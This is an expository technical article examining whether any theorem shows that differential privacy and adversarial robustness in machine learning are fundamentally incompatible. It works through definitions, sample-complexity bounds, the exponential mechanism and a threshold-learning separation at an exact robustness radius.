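# Is there an impossibility theorem for learning that is both differentially private and adversarially robust?

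## Differential privacy, adversarial robustness and where the question came from

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any single training record can affect the trained model, so that someone who studies the model learns little about any one person's data. Adversarial robustness requires a model to keep giving the right answer when someone makes a small malicious change to its input. A hospital that trains a diagnostic model on patient scans has reason to want both. Since 2019, researchers have often found in experiments that improving one weakens the other, and several have asked whether this is mathematically unavoidable. Theorists have proved that requiring both carries a penalty for linear classifiers and in some distributed settings, but nobody has proved this for neural networks.

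### Differential privacy

DP is a property of the training procedure. Take two datasets X and X′ that are neighbours, meaning that one of them contains a single extra record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

*Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) states the definition in this form. The output is the whole trained model, including its weights. The randomness is essential because a deterministic algorithm that produced different models on two neighbouring datasets would break the inequality for any δ below 1.

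Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, so that the factor e^ε is about 2.72. A hospital trains a model without Anna's record, and there is a 10% chance that the model ends up with a particular quirk, such as rating everyone in Anna's postcode as high-risk. With Anna's record added, that chance must be between 3.7% and 27%. The same inequality limits what an attacker can learn. Someone who starts out 50% sure that Anna was in the training data, and then inspects the model by any method, will end up between 27% and 73% sure. At ε = 0.1 the range shrinks to roughly 48–52%. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which allows the attacker to become nearly certain, so a large ε may formally guarantee very little.

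Pure DP means δ = 0, and approximate DP allows a small positive δ. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) describe δ as the probability with which the pure DP guarantee may break, which is slightly loose but conveys the idea. They prefer a δ smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies approximate DP with ε = 0. At δ = 1/n, it would expose one person on average.

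DP is appealing partly because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. The usual practical test of a model's privacy is membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training set. Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that a failed attack does not show that a model is safe, because a stronger one might succeed. Abadi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the training procedure, sees the model's parameters and may even control all the other training records. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed DP successfully.

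The standard way to train a neural network under DP is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues set out. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent picks a random batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which the model's weights should move to fit that example better), averages the gradients and takes a step. Before averaging, DP-SGD clips any gradient longer than a threshold C by scaling it down to length C. With C = 1, for example, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth of its size. DP-SGD then adds Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation proportional to C, to the sum of the clipped gradients. Clipping limits how much one record can affect a step, and the noise hides most of the remaining effect.

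Every step uses up some privacy, and a method called a privacy accountant adds up the total. In one example, Abadi and colleagues take 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, with a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and get ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier accounting theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34 for the same run. Only the proof got tighter, so a published ε is an upper limit on the leakage and may overstate it. The noise can also hurt the model's performance. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that DP-SGD often reduces performance significantly and is very sensitive to settings such as the clipping threshold and the batch size.

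### Test-time robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks, mentions a well-known case in which computer vision models read altered images of stop signs as speed limit signs. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice.

The standard measure of exposure to such attacks is robust risk. Fix a robustness radius γ. The robust risk of a classifier h is the probability that a random test example has some input within distance γ of it on which h gives the wrong label:

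R_γ(h, D) = Pr over (x, y) drawn from D [ there is a z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ γ and h(z) ≠ y ].

At γ = 0, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate. If a linear classifier labels 95 of 100 test points correctly, its ordinary error is 5%. If 25 of those 95 points lie closer to the decision boundary than γ, an adversary can push each of them across it, so the robust risk is 30%.

In neural networks the gap can be far wider. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) trained a face classifier with no defence, and it labelled 98.25% of test images correctly. When an attack could shift each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, accuracy fell to 2.92%. The robust risk at that radius is therefore at least 97%, and it could be higher because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. Ghazi and colleagues could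 compute robust risk exactly from a formula for linear classifiers, but they note that no efficiently computable formula exists for general neural networks, so attacks give only a lower bound.

The choice of distance varies between papers: Song and colleagues measure the largest change to any one pixel, while Ghazi and colleagues use Euclidean distance. Much of the robustness literature also writes the radius as ε, which is easy to confuse with the privacy parameter of the same name.

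Adversarial training is the main defence. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Adversarial training instead reduces the average *worst-case* loss, taking the worst case over all inputs within γ of each example. Finding that worst case exactly is usually infeasible, so the common method uses an approximate search. Starting from a training image, it moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the image back to the nearest allowed point if it is more than γ away, and repeats this several times. Then it updates the weights on the altered image with the original label. Because the search can miss the true worst case, this method does not guarantee robustness. "Verifiable" defences instead compute an upper limit on the worst-case loss and train the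 model to reduce that limit. Both methods optimise over training examples, and robustness on those examples need not carry over to new ones.

### Three things that can change

Differential privacy concerns changes to a training record, while test-time robustness concerns changes to a test input. Researchers also call a model "robust" if it withstands bad training data.

| Property | What changes | What must hold |
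|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | One training record, added or removed | The probability of any output changes by at most a factor e^ε, plus δ |
| Test-time robustness | One test input, by a distance of at most γ | The predicted label is still correct |
| Corruption robustness | A fraction of the training data | The result of training is still accurate |

Corruption robustness has close mathematical ties to DP. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses some results that turn robust algorithms into private ones and others that go from privacy to robustness. "Robust" there means that an estimate survives the corruption of some fraction of its input data, so those results don't imply anything about altered stop signs. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning attacks, which alter the training process, from evasion attacks, which alter test inputs. But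 they use "robustness" more broadly, for the ability to withstand all security and privacy attacks, which would make privacy a part of robustness. Whether privacy and robustness conflict, or one implies the other, can therefore depend on which sense of "robustness" is meant.

Even with the senses kept apart, there are intuitive reasons to expect DP and robustness to support each other, and also reasons to expect them to conflict. DP and test-time robustness both require a small change to have a small effect, so a technique for one might be expected to help with the other. Ghazi and colleagues cite earlier work that used DP mechanisms to make neural networks more robust. On the other hand, adversarial training fits the model to a whole neighbourhood around each training example. Song and colleagues argue that this gives individual records more influence over the model, and DP limits that influence.

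Neither intuition settles the question, because stability under a change of training data doesn't imply stability under a change of input, or the reverse. A classifier fixed before seeing any data is perfectly private but may be trivial to fool, while the boundary of a classifier that keeps a wide margin around every test point may depend on a single training record. If there is a conflict, it has to come from learning accurately from a limited amount of data.

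### What a lower bound is

The sample complexity of a learning task is the smallest number of examples with which it can be done. An upper bound is an algorithm together with a proof that it works with a certain number of examples. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a certain number of examples, or makes at least a certain error. This includes algorithms that nobody has invented yet, which experiments cannot test.

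A small example shows how such a proof works. Suppose that all n records in a dataset carry the same bit, either all 0 or all 1, and an algorithm must report which with at least 90% probability of being right. Without privacy, one record is enough. Under pure DP, the algorithm must still output 1 with probability at least 0.9 on the all-1 dataset and at most 0.1 on the all-0 dataset. Turning one dataset into the other takes 2n steps between neighbours, n removals and n additions, and each step can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε. So 0.9 ≤ e^(2nε) · 0.1, which gives n ≥ ln 9 / (2ε), or about 1.1/ε. At ε = 0.01, any such algorithm needs at least 110 records.

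The kind of algorithm a lower bound covers matters as much as its value. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) gives a lower bound for DP-SGD that makes a single pass over shuffled data. Against a worst-case adversary, the amount of noise and the adversary's advantage over random guessing cannot both fall below explicit thresholds. This limits a widely used method, but it does not rule out a better private method, and it has no bearing on adversarial examples.

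A theorem about privacy and robustness together would normally be a separation, a proof that achieving both is harder than achieving either alone.

### How the question arose

Song and colleagues raised the question in print in 2019, at the end of an experimental study of whether defences against adversarial examples make membership inference easier. In a subsection titled "Is the conflict a fundamental principle?", they wrote that this was "difficult to judge". They saw "no direct tension" between private training data and a robust model. They linked the leakage to a failure to generalise, meaning that a model was much more robust on its training data than on new data, and thought better training might shrink that gap. But they also noted that the best robust training algorithms of the time magnified the influence of the training data.

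They also suspected that the usual distance measures were partly to blame. These measures can place images that look alike to a person far apart and images that differ in meaning close together, so models may be trained for the wrong kind of robustness. They left it to other researchers to determine whether the conflict is "fundamental", meaning that it "will hold for next generation of defenses". That is a weaker standard than a theorem, since a conflict could outlast several generations of defences simply because nobody had found the right method.

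In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, Hayes (2020) asked whether robust models *always* reduce privacy, and how the size of the training set affects the answer. Hayes argued that it is "not necessarily the case that privacy must be sacrificed to achieve robustness". One setting in which a robust model leaks less than an ordinary one is enough to disprove a universal law, but not a law restricted to, for example, certain data distributions or datasets above a certain size.

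Both papers measure privacy by resistance to membership inference. In 2021, Ghazi and colleagues described the experimental answers up to then as mixed. They called resistance to membership inference a "heuristic measure of privacy" and replaced it with DP. They then asked, "Is achieving privacy and adversarial robustness harder than achieving either criterion alone?" Song and colleagues had asked the yes-or-no question of whether a conflict is inevitable, whereas Ghazi and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of training examples needed. They also narrowed the setting to halfspaces, linear classifiers that label an input by which side of a hyperplane it falls on, because they could prove theorems about them. They closed by naming deep neural networks as a case for which a theory of private and robust learning would be "very interesting" to have.

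By 2025 the question had become part of a larger one about whether AI systems can have several desirable properties at once. Vassilev and colleagues called fully characterising such trade-offs an open research problem. They listed tensions between explainability and robustness, privacy and fairness, and accuracy and robustness, but not between privacy and robustness.

Cresswell's paper covers five properties (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification) and describes how each pair, including privacy and robustness, interacts harmfully in both directions. Cresswell recommends that theorists seek formal impossibility results that establish when such properties are "genuinely irreconcilable", so that people who build systems know whether to manage a trade-off or keep looking for a method that avoids it. Such results exist for fairness, where, as Cresswell notes,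 several common definitions of group fairness provably cannot all hold at once. For privacy and robustness, Cresswell cites experiments and reasoning about how the training methods interfere with each other. These document a conflict between DP-SGD and adversarial training as people now use them, but they do not establish that the two properties themselves conflict.

The most recent version of the question comes from work on model inversion, an attack that reconstructs recognisable features of a training class, such as the face of a person the model has learned to identify. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026), Torp and colleagues described what they called a "previously unobserved" trade-off between resistance to this attack and adversarial robustness. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), Smith,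 Torp and Breuer extended the claim to more defences and asked whether a practical defence can reduce reconstruction "without paying a corresponding cost in adversarial robustness".

The meaning of privacy changes again here, because DP protects a single record, whereas model inversion targets what a whole class of records has in common. If a face recognition model learns from 30 photographs of the same person, a pure DP guarantee of ε = 1 per photograph permits a factor of e^30 for all of them together, which is almost no protection. A theorem about DP might therefore not answer the question that Smith and colleagues asked. One working defence would be enough to answer yes, but answering no would require a proof that covers every practical defence, and nobody has yet defined "practical" mathematically.

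## What an impossibility theorem would have to prove

A claim that privacy and robustness "fundamentally" conflict could mean at least five things, which differ most in what it would take to avoid the conflict.

| Result | What it would state | What would get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Outright incompatibility | No algorithm achieves both properties, however much data it has | Nothing |
| Separation in sample complexity | Achieving both takes more examples than achieving either alone | More data |
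| Trade-off in achievable error | Under DP, some avoidable robust risk remains even as the dataset grows without limit | Nothing, except accepting less of one property |
| Computational barrier | The data contain enough information, but no fast algorithm can extract it | More computing time |
| Result about one algorithm | A particular method, such as DP-SGD, cannot deliver both | Another method |

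How much a separation matters depends on its size. A hospital that needs twice as many scans to get both privacy and robustness can probably find them, but if it needs more scans than there are patients in the world, getting both is impossible in practice. For halfspaces under pure DP, Ghazi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed for both properties together grows with the number of input dimensions, while the number needed for either property alone does not.

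A trade-off in achievable error is a stronger claim, because more data would not remove it. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, proved one for DP and fairness. Their data consist of a few large subpopulations and many tiny ones, like the rare combinations of attributes in a collection of face photographs. The number of tiny subpopulations grows in proportion to the dataset, so however large the dataset gets, many of them contribute one record or none. A private algorithm cannot rely on a label it has seen only once. Sanyal and colleagues considered (ε, δ)-DP algorithms with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on any subpopulation they have seen more than once. For some distributions of this kind, every such algorithm has an overall error of at most 2.5%, but its error on the tiny subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. If the number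 of subpopulations were fixed, more data would eventually close the gap, because each subpopulation would appear often enough for a private algorithm to learn its label.

Computational barriers are known for robustness alone and for privacy alone. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task in which a fast algorithm can find an accurate linear classifier and the data contain enough information to find a robust one. They proved that no fast statistical-query algorithm, which sees approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples, can find a robust one. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* proves computational lower bounds for private estimation. Proving a barrier to having both properties would require a task that has a fast private algorithm and a fast robust algorithm, and a proof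 that no fast algorithm for that task is both.

Results about one algorithm are the easiest to obtain. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), for example, derives a bound on the adversarial test loss of small networks trained with DP-SGD and infers that the privacy noise can make them easier to attack.

### Why outright incompatibility fails for finite classes

Learning can be both private and robust whenever the algorithm chooses from a finite set of classifiers and at least one of them is robust. The short proof uses McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism, which makes a private random choice that favours options with high scores. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) used it to build a private training algorithm for any finite set of classifiers, scoring each classifier by its ordinary errors. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) notes that the mechanism works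 for any bounded loss, so it also works for robust errors, which count each record as 0 or 1.

Let H be the finite set, and let h* be a classifier in H with zero robust risk at radius γ. Given a dataset X of n records, score each classifier h in H by

q(X, h) = −(number of records (x, y) in X for which h(z) ≠ y for some z within γ of x).

Then pick h at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε · q(X, h) / 2).

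This is private because adding or removing one record changes every score by at most 1. Each classifier's weight, exp(εq/2), therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of all the weights. The probability of picking h is its weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is pure DP. This holds even though the adversary can choose among infinitely many altered inputs z around each x, because they all belong to one record, which can add only one error. Adversarial training may well give individual records more influence, as Song and colleagues argued, but robustness does not require it.

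The choice is also accurate. Suppose that the best classifier in H makes k robust errors on the dataset. Its weight is e^(−εk/2), and a classifier with at least k + t errors has a weight of at most e^(−ε(k+t)/2). The probability of picking that worse classifier is therefore at most e^(−εt/2). There are at most |H| such classifiers, so the probability of picking any of them is at most |H| · e^(−εt/2), the same bound that *Private Learning and Sanitization* (2014) gives for ordinary errors. Setting this equal to β, solving for t and dividing by n shows that, with probability at least 1 − β,

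excess empirical robust error ≤ 2(ln|H| + ln(1/β)) / (εn).

"Empirical" here means measured on the training data, and "excess" means above the error of the best classifier in H. With a million classifiers, ε = 1, β = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the bound is 2(13.8 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 0.034. Since h* makes no robust errors on any dataset drawn from the distribution, the chosen classifier makes them on at most 33 of the 1,000 records.

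The last step is to extend the bound from the training data to new data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true robust risk of a single classifier fixed in advance exceeds its empirical robust error by more than ρ with probability at most e^(−2nρ²). The probability that this happens for at least one classifier in H is therefore at most |H| · e^(−2nρ²). With the same numbers, setting this bound to 0.05 gives a sampling term of ρ ≈ 0.092. Adding the privacy term shows that the private classifier has a robust risk of at most about 13%, with probability at least 90%. With 100,000 records, the privacy term falls to 0.0003 and the sampling term to 0.009, for a total below 1%. Both terms go to zero as n grows, so privacy and robustness are compatible here. Most of the remaining error comes from the sampling term, which would also appear in this analysis for a non-private learner.

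If no classifier in H is perfectly robust, a similar argument shows that the privately chosen classifier comes close to the best one in H. *What Can We Learn Privately?* gives the general bound for ordinary errors. A number of examples proportional to (ln|H| + ln(1/β)) · max(1/(εα), 1/α²) is enough to get within α of the best classifier. The standard non-private bound already includes the 1/α² factor, so privacy makes this bound worse only when ε is smaller than α.

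The million classifiers form a finite set, and every neural network on a computer also belongs to one. A network with a million 32-bit weights is one of at most 2^32,000,000 possible networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. If any of those networks is robust, a private learner with enough data can find one nearly as robust. At ε = 1, reducing the privacy term to 1% takes about 4.4 billion examples. This is an upper bound, and a better algorithm might need far fewer.

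In its plain form, the algorithm is impractical to run because it has to score all 2^32,000,000 networks. Scoring even one requires checking, for each training example, whether the network misclassifies any altered input nearby, and there is no efficient way to do that for general networks. Replacing the exact check with a fixed attack would keep the privacy guarantee, since each record would still add at most one error, but the robustness guarantee would then cover only that attack. So the argument rules out outright incompatibility between privacy and robustness for such networks, but it doesn't rule out a large separation in sample complexity or a computational barrier.

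The argument also does not apply to infinite sets of classifiers, because ln|H| is then infinite. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* points out that, under pure DP, some infinite classes can be impossible to learn even though they are very simple by the usual measure. For those classes, privacy and accuracy conflict even without an adversary.

### The incompatibility theorem for privacy and fairness

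Theorists have proved that DP is outright incompatible with a different property, fairness. That result looks like the theorem people want for robustness, but it depends on a detail that is easy to miss.

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, asked whether a private classifier can have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across two groups. They stated that DP sometimes rules out exact equality, even for an algorithm with full access to the data distribution. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof. The proof needs a certain classifier to be unfair on a distribution it constructs, but the classifier is fair on that distribution. Agarwal still thought the statement was correct, and proved a stronger one. If an algorithm satisfies pure DP for any finite ε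 and always outputs an approximately fair classifier, then it can output only constant classifiers, which give everybody the same answer.

If an ε-differentially private algorithm outputs a classifier h with positive probability on one dataset, it must also do so on every neighbouring dataset, because the first probability is at most e^ε times the second. A chain of neighbours connects any two datasets, so h has positive probability on all of them. Since the algorithm never outputs an unfair classifier, h must be fair for every possible population.

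The second step shows that only constant classifiers can do this. Suppose h decides on loans, and it rejects an applicant from group 0 and accepts an applicant from group 1. A population could consist entirely of people who look like one of these two applicants, with nearly all of those from group 0 repaying and nearly all of those from group 1 defaulting. On that population h is grossly unfair by any common definition, so h cannot be a possible output. The same construction works with the groups swapped.

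Agarwal's version allows approximate fairness, where the groups' error rates differ somewhat, but it requires δ to be exactly zero and the output to be fair with certainty. Suppose instead that the algorithm may output an unfair classifier with a tiny probability β. A chain of up to 2n neighbours connects two datasets of n records, as in the single-bit example earlier. We can then conclude only that the classifiers that are unfair on the second dataset have a total probability of at most e^(2nε) · β on the first. For n = 100 and ε = 1, e^(2nε) is about 10^87, so even with β = 10⁻⁸⁰ the bound is far above 1 and no longer restricts the algorithm.

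The theorem's conclusion can fail when its requirements are relaxed. In the same paper as their negative result, Cummings and colleagues showed that a private learner can be approximately fair *with high probability*. Allowing a positive δ also breaks the chain between datasets, because an output can then have probability δ on one dataset and zero on its neighbour. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues designed two algorithms with guarantees of both DP and equalized odds, meaning equal false positive and true positive rates across groups. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains that these algorithms do not contradict the theorem because they do not use pure DP. Sanyal and colleagues objected to the earlier theorems on similar grounds, adding that pure DP is rare in practice. Agarwal also pointed out that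 the theorem allows any distribution, and suggested restricting the distributions and relaxing the requirement of certainty as future work.

The same trick would give a "theorem" about robustness. If all the labels in a dataset are flipped, a classifier that is right on more than half of the original records is wrong on more than half of the flipped ones. By the chain argument, no pure-DP algorithm can be *certain*, whatever the training set, to output a classifier that beats chance on it, let alone a robust one. This is correct but has nothing to do with adversarial examples. Pure DP rules out certainty about almost anything that depends on the data, and the exponential mechanism gives even the worst classifier in H a small chance of being picked.

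### What a convincing theorem must show

A correct theorem can thus fail to answer the question. It is evidence of a conflict between privacy and robustness only if it proves that each property is achievable alone for the same problem, and that achieving both together is impossible or harder.

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning without privacy needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case over data distributions, up to a constant factor. This holds whatever alterations the adversary can make. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, about (d + ln(1/β))/α examples are enough to get the robust risk down to α with probability 1 − β, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Their method takes subsets of the training data,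 keeping or dropping each example with equal probability, finds a classifier with the fewest robust errors on each subset, and combines these classifiers by vote. In its exact form, the method uses every subset and no randomness, so it isn't differentially private.

The vote may produce a classifier outside the original class, which makes this an *improper* learner. A *proper* learner has to output a member of the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite an earlier proof that, for one class of VC dimension 1 and a suitable set of alterations, no proper learner can learn robustly, even without privacy. A theorem that no proper learner is both private and robust might therefore just restate a known weakness of proper learners. The results for privacy alone and for robustness alone have to concern the same kind of learner as the joint result. They should also concern the same distributions because, as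 Hanneke and Shaeiri note, robustness requires extra data in some settings with a specific distribution.

Privacy alone can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs, so an impossibility theorem must show a difficulty that privacy alone doesn't explain. *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (Stemmer and Tsfadia, 2026) constructs a sequence of classes, all with VC dimension 2. At a fixed accuracy, a non-private learner needs only a constant number of examples for any of them. A private learner with ε = 1 and δ = n^(−1.1) needs at least on the order of L·ln L, even if it is improper. L is the Littlestone dimension, roughly the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that sees examples one at a time, and it can be arbitrarily large in this construction. If a robustness requirement were added to these classes, private and robust learning would look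 far harder than robust learning alone, but privacy would have caused the whole difference.

The same mistake is possible when the other requirement rules out non-trivial accuracy by itself. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) revisits the fairness theorem without the privacy requirement and shows that, for some data sources, fairness alone makes it impossible to beat a constant classifier. In one example with four kinds of people, the most accurate classifier is right 68.75% of the time, and answering yes to everyone is right 65% of the time. Once the classifier must have the same true positive rate in both groups, nothing beats answering yes to everyone. On data like these, DP is not what prevents a fair classifier from beating a constant one.

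A sound comparison therefore needs the penalty for privacy alone, for robustness alone and for both together. The joint penalty should exceed the larger single penalty by more than a constant factor, because the sum of the two single penalties is at most twice the larger one. Jagielski and colleagues reported trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and privacy that "emerge only when requiring all three properties", and a theorem about privacy and robustness should likewise show a trade-off that emerges only when both are required.

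The theorem must also cover every algorithm. A lower bound for DP-SGD leaves out other private methods, one for proper learners leaves out voting schemes, and one for pure DP leaves out approximate DP, which most people use. Each restriction can make the theorem easier to prove, but learning that is both private and robust might still be possible for the algorithms it leaves out. The most convincing result would hold for improper learners under approximate DP with no limit on running time. It should also allow the learner some probability of failure, because pure DP already rules out success with certainty.

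Finally, the result should still hold when the private algorithm is allowed a slightly smaller robustness radius. Suppose that some classifier is correct on every input within γ of the data. A theorem could require the private algorithm to match that radius exactly, but the algorithm might then fail only because the privacy noise had moved the decision boundary slightly. Someone who wants protection against changes of 8 brightness levels would hardly call private training impossible if it could protect against changes of 7.2. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe a line of work on this relaxation, called tolerant robustness, which compares a learner's performance at one radius with that of the best classifier at a slightly larger radius. Even with this allowance, fully proper learning is impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1. Ghazi and colleagues make a similar allowance in their theorems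 by assuming that a halfspace with radius γ exists and requiring the algorithm to achieve only 0.9γ. They note that some gap is necessary because, with equal radii, no finite number of examples is enough for a proper private learner of halfspaces.

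## A case in which privacy and robustness together are impossible

The exponential mechanism achieves both privacy and robustness only when the set of classifiers is finite. For an infinite set, the two can be incompatible. The simplest example is the set of thresholds on a line. A threshold classifier h_t labels a number x as +1 if x ≥ t and as −1 otherwise. A doctor who calls every blood pressure reading of 140 or more "high" is using a threshold at t = 140.

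Without privacy, thresholds are easy to learn. A learner can put the threshold at the smallest positive example, or label everything −1 if there isn't one. Its only mistakes are on positive points smaller than any positive example it saw. With n examples, the chance that such points make up more than 5% of the distribution is at most 0.95^n, so 59 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

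### Why private algorithms fail on a continuum

*Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (Bun, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proves that no proper learner can learn thresholds privately when the inputs can be any real numbers. The proof uses a simpler task, the interior point problem, which is to output any number between the smallest and the largest of n given numbers. A private threshold learner would solve this problem if it were trained on the n numbers with the lower half labeled −1 and the upper half labeled +1. A threshold outside the range of the data gets half of these labels wrong, so any threshold that does better must lie inside the range.

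The proof builds harder and harder datasets. Suppose private algorithms fail on some distribution of n whole numbers x₁, …, xₙ, each smaller than S. The next dataset starts with a random number y₀ that has S digits. For each i, the number yᵢ has the same first xᵢ digits as y₀, and the rest of its digits are random. If y₀ begins 58213, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, then y₁ begins 58 and y₂ begins 5821.

Suppose a private algorithm solves the interior point problem for n + 1 numbers, and we run it on all the y's. Its answer lies between numbers that all begin 58, so it begins 58 too. In general, it shares at least as many digits with y₀ as the smallest x. It is unlikely to share more digits than the largest x, because the later digits of y₀ appear in only one record, and a private algorithm can do little better than guess them. The number of shared digits therefore probably lies between the smallest and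 the largest x, which solves the problem that private algorithms were supposed to fail on.

So if n records are too few for a range of size S, then n + 1 records are too few for a range of size b^S, where b is the base in which the digits are written. The number of records must therefore grow at least in proportion to log\*|X|, where |X| is the number of possible inputs and log\* is the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm before the result is at most 1. This function grows very slowly. It equals 5 for 2^64 and still equals 5 for 2^65,536, which has almost 20,000 digits. But it has no upper limit, so no finite number of records is enough on a continuum.

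The proof requires δ to shrink fast enough as n grows. Bun and colleagues use δ ≤ 1/(50n²) and note that any non-increasing δ whose sum over all n converges would also work. Some condition of this kind is necessary. Without one, an algorithm could pick 59 records at random and learn from those alone, with no noise. Changing one record matters only if it is among the 59, so the algorithm satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 59/n, and it learns thresholds on a continuum. This guarantee gives almost no protection, since an algorithm that published the 59 records outright would also satisfy it.

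An improper learner can output any function, not necessarily a threshold, so the interior point argument doesn't apply. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) handles this case with Ramsey theory, which shows that very large structures always contain large uniform parts. Here it implies that for any algorithm there is a large set of inputs on which the chance of labeling a new point +1 depends almost entirely on how many of the m training points lie below that point. If the learner is accurate, this chance has to climb from roughly 1/3 or less to roughly 2/3 or more, so it must jump by at least 1/(4m) at one of the training points. Moving that training point moves the jump, so the distribution of the output reveals the position of a single record, which DP is meant to hide. Alon and colleagues showed that a private learner allows at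 most 2^O(m² log² m) such positions, but a continuum has infinitely many.

The theorem covers algorithms whose error is at most 1/16 with probability at least 15/16, at ε = 0.1 and with δ on the order of 1/(m² log m). Every such algorithm needs at least on the order of log\*|X| examples. A learner with a larger ε doesn't avoid this bound, because running it on a small random part of a larger dataset lowers ε to 0.1, and the larger dataset is still finite.

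### Adding robustness at the exact radius

A margin between the two classes removes the obstacle. Suppose some threshold t\* between 0 and 1 has zero robust risk at radius γ = 0.01. Every positive example is then at or above t\* + 0.01, and every negative example is below t\* − 0.01. One of the 50 candidate thresholds 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99 lies within 0.01 of t\*, so it classifies all the data correctly. The exponential mechanism can choose among these candidates privately. With |H| = 50, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, its error bound of 2(ln|H| + ln(1/β))/(εn) falls to 5% at n = 277. This bound covers only error on the training data before the adversary moves any points.

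The bounds on the interval containing t\* matter. Whole numbers are one unit apart, so a threshold between any two neighboring whole numbers can have a margin of almost 1/2. Alon and colleagues' theorem still applies to these thresholds because there are infinitely many of them.

Robustness without privacy is also easy on these data. The learner can put the threshold at a distance γ below the smallest positive example in the sample. No adversary can then push a negative example across it, and the only positive examples that can be misclassified are those below the smallest one in the sample. By the same calculation as before, 59 examples are enough.

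Privacy alone and robustness alone are thus both easy to achieve here, but no private algorithm can be robust at the full radius γ. Suppose, for contradiction, that A is such an algorithm. Take an ordinary threshold problem on a continuum, with no margin, in which each example is a pair (z, y) with y = ±1. Before training, replace every (z, y) by (z + γy, y), which moves the positive points up by γ and the negative points down by γ.

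A can handle the moved data because h_t\* classifies them correctly even after perturbations of up to γ. If z was positive, then z ≥ t\*, and every point within γ of z + γ is at least z, so h_t\* labels all of them +1. The same argument works for negative points. A therefore outputs a classifier h with low robust risk on the moved data. The original point z is exactly γ away from its new position, so whenever h is right on everything within γ of the moved point, it is right on z. The ordinary error of h on the original data is therefore no larger than its robust risk on the moved data.

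The procedure moves each record independently of the others, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours and the procedure is exactly as private as A. It would therefore privately learn thresholds on a continuum, which Alon and colleagues proved impossible.

Ghazi and colleagues' remark about equal radii concerns proper learners of halfspaces and relies on Bun and colleagues' lower bound. The one-dimensional version follows from the threshold theorems by the short argument above. That argument does not require h to be a threshold, so Alon and colleagues' theorem extends it to improper learners.

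For example, let γ be 0.01, and suppose that the negative points come arbitrarily close to 0.49 from below while the positive points start at 0.51. Any threshold from 0.49 to 0.51 classifies the data correctly, but only a threshold at exactly 0.5 is robust at radius 0.01. A private algorithm has to randomise its output, so it needs a range of acceptable thresholds, but robustness at radius γ leaves only one.

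This separation is unusually strong because each property is achievable alone on the same data, and the proof covers improper learners, approximate DP and algorithms that sometimes fail. However, the result depends on the radius being exact.

### How little slack is needed

If the algorithm only has to be robust at radius 0.9γ, every threshold from 0.499 to 0.501 works in the example. In general, any threshold within 0.1γ of t\* is robust at 0.9γ, and a grid with spacing 0.2γ always contains one. For t\* between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.01, the spacing is 0.002, which gives 500 candidates. The exponential mechanism, scoring each candidate by its robust errors, needs about 370 examples to bring the empirical robust error down to 5% at ε = 1 and β = 0.05. With about 2,600 examples, the robust risk on new data is also below 5% with probability at least 90%, by Hoeffding's inequality.

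The same calculation works for any radius short of γ:

| Required radius | Candidate thresholds | Examples for 5% empirical robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (privacy only) | 50 | 277 |
| 0.9γ | 500 | 369 |
| 0.99γ | 5,000 | 461 |
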